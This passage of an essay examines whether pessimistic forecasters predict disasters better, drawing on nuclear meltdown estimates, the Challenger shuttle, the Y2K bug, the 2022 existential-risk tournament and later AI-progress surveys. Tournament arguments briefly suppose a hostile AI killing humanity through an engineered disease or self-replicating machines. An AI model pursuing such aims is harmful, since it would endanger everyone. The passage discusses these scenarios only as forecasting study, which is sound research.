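| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 3,430 | 0.07% |
| Raju, with three reactors at Fukushima | 8 | 2,570 | Not calculated, because the three melts were linked |

Raju argues that the three Fukushima meltdowns should be counted separately, since all three reactors contributed to the total of reactor-years. That is right for measuring the meltdown rate per reactor. But the meltdowns had the same cause, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence against the 1975 estimate.

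The result also depends on which reactors are counted. Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors, and the Chernobyl reactor was a very different Soviet design. American power reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years by the end of 2011, with one core melt on any of these counts. If the risk was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 17%, so the American record alone doesn't refute the estimate.

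Worldwide, core melts have been roughly three to eight times as frequent as the study estimated. The two lower counts are within the team's allowance for error, which was up to a factor of five, and within the industry's limit of just under four. But the industry's claim that the figures were probably too pessimistic looks wrong.

Manufacturers later published much lower figures for new designs, such as 1 in 2 million for the Westinghouse AP1000. Raju finds such low rates almost impossible to reconcile with the historical record, even allowing for large improvements in safety. But most of that record comes from older reactors, so it is better evidence against the manufacturers' confidence in their method than against any particular new design.

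In March 2016, Rose and Sweeting warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than one core-melt accident could occur within a decade, but none did. With about 443 reactors operating, their estimated rate of one accident per 3,704 reactor-years implied 1.2 accidents in ten years and a 30% chance of none, so a decade without one is only weak evidence that they were too pessimistic. They found little or no sign that operators were learning from past accidents, depending on the data they used. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports a large fall in accident frequency after Chernobyl, followed by a roughly constant rate. If reactors did become safer, a rate that includes the early accidents overstates the risk in later decades.

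### The year 2000 bug

For decades many programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so their programs could treat "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest payments or expiry dates. The consultant Peter de Jager warned of the problem in a 1993 article called "Doomsday 2000", and governments and companies then spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and preparations. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but some failures did cause harm. For example, a computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

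An uneventful start to 2000 could mean that the warnings were false or that the repairs worked. To know which, we would need to compare the risk of serious failures with and without repairs. But a country that repaired its computers could observe only what happened with repairs.

Suppose someone had forecast a 60% chance of serious failures without repairs and a 5% chance with them. If everyone makes the repairs and nothing fails, the second forecast has a Brier score of 0.0025. Scoring the first against the same outcome would give 0.36, which would penalise the forecaster for a prediction about a situation that never arose.

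Forecasters who give only one number have a harder problem, because publishing a forecast can change the risk. Suppose the risk is 60% if nobody reacts, and a published forecast of q leads people to remove a fraction q of that risk. The remaining risk is 0.6 × (1 − q), which matches the forecast only when q is 37.5%. A published forecast of 60% would reduce the risk to 24%, so it would look biased toward pessimism even though it was correct before people reacted.

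That defence might apply to a warning about the bug from 1993, but it doesn't apply to a later forecast by the economist Edward Yardeni. He put the chance of a severe global recession at 70% well after large repair programmes had begun, so he could take the repairs into account, as de Jager did when he announced in 1999 that the worst had been avoided. No such recession came in 2000, which gives Yardeni's forecast a Brier score of 0.49, though this is only one forecast.

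Countries that spent little on fixing the year 2000 bug provide partial evidence about what would have happened without the repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less repair work than the United States or Britain, and they also had few serious failures. That suggests the gloomiest warnings were wrong and that some of the spending achieved little.

But these countries don't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. They used software and equipment that foreign suppliers had already fixed, and late starters could learn from others which faults mattered. Russia also relied less on computers, and small errors in billing or record-keeping may never have reached the news. The comparison is better evidence about whether the last billions of dollars of spending were needed than about whether the first repairs to banking or telephone systems were.

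### Why some estimates were better

Whether forecasters used failure records best explains the differences. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's range safety officer had examined nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets were unmanned. They wrote that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

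Choosing a reference class, the group of comparable cases that supplies the base rate, still takes judgment. Benjamin and colleagues found that 28% of the first five launches of new rocket systems failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. A 28% estimate would have been too high for the shuttle, whose first five flights all succeeded, but much closer to Hamlin's later estimate than 1 in 100,000 was.

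Records of a machine's failures were more useful for estimating its risk than experience of working closely with it. Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the main engines as well as anyone, but their risk estimate was about 30 times lower than that of Marshall's engineers. Rocketdyne also sold the engines. Feynman suspected that NASA's managers exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, though he allowed that they might have believed their own figure.

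Rasmussen's team worked under similar pressure. Wellock writes that officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which started the study, wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Yet the team's estimate was too low by a factor of about three to eight, while the shuttle managers' was too low by a factor of nearly 1,500. Incentives probably push estimates in a predictable direction, for AI as well as spacecraft, but starting from recorded failures seems to limit the error.

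Pessimism about the parts of a machine can also make the estimate for the whole machine too pessimistic. In the early Apollo programme, analysts used cautious, high failure rates for each subsystem. If a spacecraft has 100 essential parts, each with a 0.1% chance of failing, it has a 90% chance of working. Tripling each failure rate to be safe lowers the calculated chance to 74%. With 1,000 such parts, the true chance is 37% and the calculated one is 5%.

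The risk estimates for Apollo were so pessimistic that NASA turned away from this kind of analysis. *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* attributes the shuttle's unnecessarily risky design to that decision. If so, overestimating Apollo's risk helped lead NASA to underestimate the shuttle's. The agency's estimates went from far too high to far too low within about two decades, and changes in method explain this better than forecasters' temperament does.

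### Whose warnings people remember

People who warn of a disaster become famous if it happens, while most false alarms are forgotten. Suppose 1,000 engineers each warn that their own project will end in disaster, and 20 of the projects do, for reasons that none of the engineers foresaw. Investigators will look for people who gave warnings and find those 20. People will remember these engineers for being right, although 98% of the warnings were wrong.

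People rarely review a warning when nothing goes wrong, because most warnings have no deadline and no commission investigates a shuttle flight that goes well. The year 2000 bug was an exception, because its date was fixed and the repairs were expensive enough that people asked afterwards whether they had been necessary.

The choice of cases has the same problem. Researchers have studied risk estimates for the shuttle and nuclear power so much partly because both had disasters, so these cases will tend to make official estimates look too optimistic. Technologies that turned out safer than their designers feared get less attention, but a study would have to include them to measure how often the more pessimistic engineer is right.

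Estimates recorded before the outcome avoid part of the problem. Weatherwax made his 1 in 35 estimate in 1983, three years before Challenger was lost, so it counts as a success for a pessimistic forecast. Feynman's criticism of NASA's managers, however convincing, came after the accident.

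## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, Philip Tetlock's research team and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of the worst disasters that could befall humanity. Nobody can score those estimates yet, but the participants also answered short-range questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. Researchers can use these to check whether the people who gave catastrophe the highest chances were better or worse forecasters. A pessimist here is someone who made gloomy forecasts, since the organisers compared people by their forecasts rather than their temperament.

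### How the tournament worked

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological dangers, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change, while 15 studied long-run risks in general. In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers promised questions with time spans of under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. The tournament had 59 questions, or 172 if parts about different dates or quantities are counted separately.

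Participants first made their forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, which the organisers later merged into mixed teams. In the fourth stage, each mixed team could read another team's arguments before its members made their final forecasts.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. They could not wait until 2100 to pay people, so for later dates they rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the others would forecast. They also gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

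### What the two groups predicted

The overall medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (July 2023). Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction includes the world's population falling below 5,000. In the last two rows, the experts are only those who specialised in that row's danger.

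| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

Specialists and superforecasters were much further apart in percentage points on extinction from AI than on extinction from nuclear weapons, but the ratio between their forecasts was almost the same for both. AI specialists and nuclear specialists have different training, yet each group thought its own danger was seven or eight times as likely to end humanity as the superforecasters did. This suggests that the disagreement was probably not just a technical dispute about AI.

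The two groups were closer on catastrophe than on extinction. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast suggests, roughly, that experts expected about 30% of catastrophes to end in extinction and superforecasters about 11%. Participants who gave low figures often argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard. One team argued that a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down all of the two million people who live in the Sahara, or the roughly ten thousand who belong to peoples who avoid contact with the outside world. Participants who gave higher figures replied that an AI would not need to search for anyone if it released an engineered disease or built self-replicating machines.

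Some of the disagreement was about how fast AI would progress. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction if AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070.

| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
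| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |

When both groups assumed an arrival date for AGI, the gap between their extinction estimates for 2100 narrowed only a little, so they seem to have disagreed about more than when AGI would arrive. When the forecast was extended by another century, the superforecasters' estimate tripled and the experts' hardly rose, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how quickly harm would follow AGI. These figures are uncertain because only 21 to 23 AI experts answered and the survey's definition of extinction was less precise than the tournament's.

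Experts and superforecasters agreed more about which risks to prioritise than about how likely those risks were. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version of the results published in a forecasting journal, found that months of argument did not materially change either side's views. They think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions so distant that no result could embarrass them. One superforecaster's simpler explanation was that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters also suspected that recent progress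 in AI was hype of the kind that had disappointed people before, and this participant could not get them to look at it closely.

### Why fears of different disasters went together

People who gave high probabilities to disaster from AI also tended to give high probabilities to biological and nuclear disasters. This pattern is the closest the tournament comes to measuring a pessimistic disposition. Psychologists measure traits in much the same way, by asking several questions and checking that people who score high on one score high on the others.

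If general pessimism produced this pattern, it should appear in other forecasts too. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about the progress of green hydrogen and carbon capture, which would be surprising in a generally pessimistic group. Neither finding is decisive, because different specialists may account for the climate technology and AI forecasts, and temperament might matter only where evidence is thin, as it is for 2100. Still, a person who expects an ordinary amount of bad news by 2024 and a great deal by 2100 does not look like someone who agrees that "If something can go wrong for me, it will."

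A general belief about the world could also explain the pattern. Someone who thinks that modern societies are fragile, with food and power supplies that would collapse after a large shock, has a reason to raise every estimate of extinction. Someone impressed by how people survived past plagues and wars has a reason to lower them all. The experts' higher implied chance that a catastrophe becomes an extinction fits this explanation, as does the similar ratio for AI and nuclear weapons. If it is correct, the estimates would be correlated because they share a premise, and a critic should dispute that premise rather than the forecaster's personality.

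The dangers also overlap. Several teams wrote that AI might cause a catastrophe by helping to start a nuclear war or by designing a pathogen, so anyone who expects dangerous AI has some reason to expect more nuclear and biological disasters too. Forecasts about asteroids and volcanoes could help separate worry about AI from a belief that society is fragile, since AI can't cause an impact or an eruption. Only people who think society is fragile should give those events a higher chance of killing everyone.

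Estimates of different risks may be correlated because people use small numbers differently, and this explanation may be the hardest to exclude. Suppose everyone in a group thinks that AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases could end humanity but almost certainly won't. If half of them expressed this as "1%" and the other half as "0.001%", their estimates for the three dangers would be almost perfectly correlated, even though they all agree.

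The tournament's forecasts vary so widely that such habits could have a large effect on them. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reanalyses the forecasts as yearly risks. When these are converted back to totals for 2023 to 2100 and answers of exactly zero are excluded, the middle 90% of forecasts range from about one in a million to 37% for extinction from AI, and from about 1 in 140,000 to 4% for extinction from nuclear weapons. Seven people gave extinction from AI a zero chance, and six of them were superforecasters.

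Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that gave them almost no practice with very small probabilities, because the Brier score barely separates a forecast of 0.1% from one in a million when an event doesn't happen. For human extinction, that is a thousandfold difference in risk.

### Percentages and odds

The Institute also surveyed members of the public and found that the format of a question could change their answers. When people gave the risk of extinction as a percentage, their median estimate was 5%. When they gave it as odds, their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

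The two versions of the survey also gave different example probabilities, which may have caused some or most of the drop. Either way, few of these people can have had a definite number in mind. Percentages make people think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, so someone who means "very unlikely" may answer 1% or 5%. Odds remind people of lotteries and lightning strikes, so the same person can say "one in ten million" without feeling that the answer is extreme.

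One of the Institute's researchers expected the format to have a weaker effect on tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems reasonable, but a weaker effect could still explain the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters, which is only a factor of eight. If the format moved the experts' answers by a factor of ten and didn't affect the superforecasters', it would account for the whole gap, and that shift would be far smaller than the one in the public survey. Nobody has published a test of this on the tournament participants.

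The tournament may also have influenced its participants by showing them earlier estimates. The notes for the question on AI listed seven estimates of the risk, and four were exactly 5%. A critic has suggested that experts stayed close to this figure while superforecasters were better at ignoring it. Examples can also hold estimates down. A participant who gave extinction from AI a 22% chance suspected that others did not want to go above a well-known estimate of 10%, which they treated as the most alarming answer a sensible person could give.

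Two experts who give estimates of 3% and 0.3% may therefore disagree less than they seem to. It would help to know whether both used the same format, saw the same examples, and ranked the dangers in the same order.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

To reward forecasts about 2050 and 2100, the organisers asked participants to predict the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. Those whose predictions came closest had the highest "intersubjective accuracy". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued before the tournament that ordinary scoring suits this subject badly because feedback on accuracy arrives so slowly. Intersubjective accuracy can be measured at once because it is based on other people's answers.

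Among both experts and superforecasters, participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The best-scoring fifth of experts often gave estimates about ten times lower than experts overall. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters.

Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. If people who understand others' views also understand the world, this is evidence against the more pessimistic forecasts. Earlier research gives some support to that idea, because people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to be accurate on short-range questions. But low estimates and high scores could be linked without any such understanding.

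People often assume that others think roughly as they do. Suppose the true median forecast in a group is 1%, and each member guesses that it is halfway between 1% and their own forecast. A member who forecasts 21% will guess 11%, missing by ten percentage points. A member who forecasts 0.1% will guess 0.55%, missing by less than half a point. No forecast can be more than one point below the median, so the worst guesses all come from members with high forecasts. Optimistic members therefore score better, even though they know no more about disasters or about their colleagues.

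Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how much risk other people would forecast. This shows that they misjudged other forecasters, but not that they misjudged the danger. Someone who predicts a group's median perfectly gets the top score even if that median is ten times too low.

Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting superforecasters' views, but no better at predicting experts' views. Many of them had discussed forecasts with one another for years, which may have taught them how their colleagues think but little about AI or engineered diseases.

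### The first 38 results

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the questions that had resolved, which covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, well within what chance could produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the third percentile.

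Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on four tests. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
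| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better here because they forecast faster progress. They were also more afraid of AI than the other group, but the scores on these tests do not show whether that fear was justified. The four results are closely related, since general improvements in language models raised scores on all four tests.

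On climate technology both groups expected too much, and the experts' medians were further from the truth.

| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, so the overall tie depends partly on which questions were asked.

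Individual forecasters on average failed to outperform either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, both of which suit such rules. Combining forecasts greatly improved accuracy, as it had with Tetlock's hedgehogs. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

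### Short-range accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped to use the short-range scores to judge the long-range forecasts. If the people who were right about 2024 had mostly feared extinction, or mostly dismissed it, that would have been a reason to lean towards their view of 2100. But the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When the Institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy, their median estimates of risk by 2100 did not consistently rise or fall as accuracy increased.

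This is the most direct evidence available on whether people who are pessimistic about technology are better forecasters. On this evidence, someone who puts the probability of extinction at 20% is about as likely to be good at forecasting the next two or three years as someone who puts it at one in a million. It therefore doesn't support trusting pessimists as clear-sighted or dismissing them as having poor judgment.

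A weak relation between accuracy and pessimism could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual standard, and luck can hide a real relation. If luck caused three quarters of the variation in participants' scores on these 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear, on average, as only 0.15. The result is therefore strong evidence against a close link in either direction, but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

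The 38 resolved questions also provide less evidence than 38 independent questions would. The tournament's 172 items came from 59 questions, about three items each. If the resolved items follow the same pattern, they amount to around 13 separate questions, and some of those, such as the AI benchmarks, had correlated results. A near-zero correlation across the whole list could also hide opposite results in different fields. People who expected rapid change everywhere would have been more accurate on AI but less accurate on green hydrogen.

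The tournament's result deserves more weight than hand-picked examples that point to a different conclusion, because it includes everyone who took part, whatever they believed. One such example is Samotsvety, a small team with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, which has put the risk of AI catastrophe higher than the average superforecaster in the tournament did. The person who made this comparison admitted that the sample was tiny and that people are more likely to notice the team if they already share its worries.

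### Who took part, and who left

Critics have objected most often to how the organisers recruited experts. The organisers contacted university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised through blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and they take extinction risks unusually seriously. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk.

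People rarely choose to work on a danger they consider negligible, so a group recruited this way will give higher estimates than specialists in general. The organisers acknowledged that their experts were not representative of their fields. The objection seriously weakens any claim that "AI experts put the risk of extinction at 3%". It weakens the finding about accuracy less, because that finding compares individuals with different views and doesn't need a representative sample. But if alarmed people in this movement were unusually good or bad at forecasting, the result might not apply to alarmed people elsewhere.

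The experts also dropped out more often, with 51% leaving before the end compared with 19% of the superforecasters. That left 39 experts and 72 superforecasters who completed all four stages. Those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. The organisers kept the dropouts in the relevant analyses, and forecasts changed so little over the months that dropping out probably did not move the medians much. It could have mattered more for persuasion, since the mixed teams lost half of the experts who were supposed to convince the superforecasters.

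Some participants complained that colleagues had given an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and that one had predicted fewer than 100 people would be born in the future. One participant thought only about a third of their team had joined in the discussion. Careless answers add noise, which would hide any relation between accuracy and risk estimates.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two assessments of the original report, *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of that report with the journal version, lists the points The Unjournal raised, including the lack of training for participants, possible anchoring on the earlier forecasts in the question notes, the uneven dropout, and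 confidence intervals that did not capture the uncertainty properly. An interval around a group's median shows how much the median might change with a different set of similar participants. It can be narrow even when every member of the group is deeply unsure, and it doesn't allow for the possibility that the whole group is wrong.

In a passage of the journal version that *Deep Analysis* quotes, Karger and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the design: participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and people find it harder to abandon a position they have taken in public. The researchers suggest that a future tournament should keep judgments anonymous throughout. If they are right, the failure to converge is weaker evidence about the strength of either side's arguments than it seemed. The Institute later brought a smaller group of worried and sceptical forecasters together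 for longer discussions.

Someone with a perfect score on the short-range questions might still be a poor judge of risks in 2100, which depend on machines that don't exist yet and how governments would respond to them. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the large grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, found little past evidence for judging whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts. Most old long-range forecasts can't be compared with a simple baseline, the forecasters often had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate, and very few studies allow confident conclusions about what made forecasts accurate.

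The next set of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The results will show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight, but eight years is only about a tenth of the time between the forecasts and 2100.

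## Forecasts of AI progress and AI harm since 2021

Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, but the evidence for this comes from questions about only a few tests. Later surveys have covered a wider range of outcomes, including progress, such as an AI system's score on a test; dangerous capability, such as whether a system could help someone make a weapon; and actual harm, such as deaths and financial losses.

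Here, "worried" describes a forecaster who gives a high probability to an extremely bad outcome from AI. The word refers only to the forecast, since none of these surveys reports a measure of temperament.

### Early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up contests with prizes for predicting scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was about 50%. They slightly overestimated progress on another benchmark, which tests whether image-recognition systems can resist inputs designed to fool them. The contests continued until 2023.

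In 2019 Open Philanthropy had also commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy's analysis mostly scored the site's combined forecast. Such scores can show whether forecasters as a group expected too little progress, but researchers also have to ask each forecaster how worried they are to find out whether the worried ones were more accurate than the rest.

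### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a project that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, surveyed 421 people about AI progress and AI harm between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most of them came through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, meaning machines that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

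The table compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The risk ratings come from a framework that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used to track dangerous capabilities in its models.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
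| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Higher OpenAI rating for cybersecurity risk | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Higher rating for model autonomy | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
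| Higher rating for persuasion | Medium | 40% chance | Unresolved, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents' forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks, but they underestimated the Cybench score by 20 percentage points. Some of them thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on this hacking test because such scores might invite scrutiny.

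The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, so combining the two groups cancelled much of the error.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average, which is very good calibration, but on revenue they contained it only 58% of the time. The survey gave an outdated starting figure for revenue, but that explains only part of the error. Even a respondent who started from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, and expected it to triple, as the more optimistic respondents did, would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

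All three risk ratings that could be resolved went up, while the median forecasts for them averaged 52%. Respondents were furthest off on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, because many doubted that AI could give much help to people without expertise. That result is less clear-cut than a test score. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, had expected to leave the question unresolved after OpenAI replaced its framework that April, but it resolved as yes because a later model, GPT-5.2, seemed to meet the old standard.

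The answer to all three questions was yes, so the more pessimistic forecasters were bound to score better. But a rating reflects what a company thinks its model could do, and none of these results involved harm to people.

### Did the worried respondents forecast better?

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher AI benchmark results than the others did, but their forecasts were not more accurate. Their mean accuracy score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later (higher is better). If the two groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The difference is uncertain by about 0.17 either way, which is small relative to the range of individual scores (about −6 to 2), so a large advantage for either group is unlikely.

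This comparison concerns timelines and reveals little about how worried the forecasters were. In the 2026 poll of AI safety leaders, people's timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. If the link was equally weak among AI Digest's respondents, the two groups would have had similar shares of worried and unworried people.

AI Digest asked respondents about AI risk partly to see whether people who thought the risk was high forecast more or less accurately than people who thought it was low. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues charted each group's forecasts, but Epoch AI's account of the final results does not break down scores by level of concern. About a quarter of respondents, roughly 105 people, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or less. If most of them answered the benchmark questions, comparing their scores with everyone else's would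 have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation.

Some prominent forecasters who worry about AI did very well. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has written that humanity is unprepared for the more extreme things AI might do, came third. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The organisation is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and serious danger.

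These people study AI progress for a living, though, which could explain their accuracy even if their worry didn't contribute to it. The three ranks also cover only staff who agreed to be named. Compared with other respondents, the three did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than the median forecast. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

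Cotra made similar errors. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, for which she made her forecast a week before o3 appeared. She expected revenue of about $17 billion, only slightly more than the median respondent. So expecting faster progress than other people didn't always make forecasts more accurate in 2025, even though most earlier forecasts had been too low.

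### A study of biological risk

Forecasters have also badly underestimated a dangerous capability that AI already had. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Experts and superforecasters predicted when AI would reach a particular result on a virology test. They typically expected it to take years, but AI had already reached it.

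Unlike in an ordinary failed forecast, the participants were wrong about what AI models could already do. Someone with no special skill in prediction could have avoided the mistake by testing the latest models. In fields that change this quickly, the better-informed forecasters may be those who have used the newest systems, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic.

The direction of the error still matters for estimates of risk, because a participant who estimated a low risk for the next few years on the grounds that the capability seemed far off would have had to raise that estimate after learning the result. But the test did not measure how many people would want to misuse such a system, or how often safeguards and practical difficulties would stop them, so someone could have predicted the test result correctly and still overestimated the danger.

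### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

To compare forecasts of progress with forecasts of harm, researchers need to ask the same people both kinds of question over several years. The Forecasting Research Institute began doing this in June 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Every month, the institute surveys 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, together with superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The organisers sought prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel should be more representative than the tournament's experts were.

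Most of the panel's questions have not resolved, but the early results suggest that panelists expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was 5 of 15 problems, so luck could have affected the score a good deal, but the 2030 forecast was clearly too low.

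A survey in April and May 2026 produced a similar result. Panelists forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best AI at the time could manage tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new measurement put the figure at 3.1 hours. In less than three weeks, AI had made about 84% of the progress that the median expert expected by December.

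The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that panelists had already raised their expectations by the time of that survey. The institute asked in the summer of 2025, and again in that survey, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture.

| Group | Mean in 2025 | Mean in 2026 | Change |
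|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A forecaster who has already accounted for everything known should expect to revise upward about as much as downward, so if a whole group revises upward, its earlier forecasts were probably too low. The shift here was modest, however, with only 15% of the experts and superforecasters raising their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowering it by more than one point.

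Other groups' forecasts have also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date AI researchers gave for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Question wording can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years, so they are much less precise than they look.

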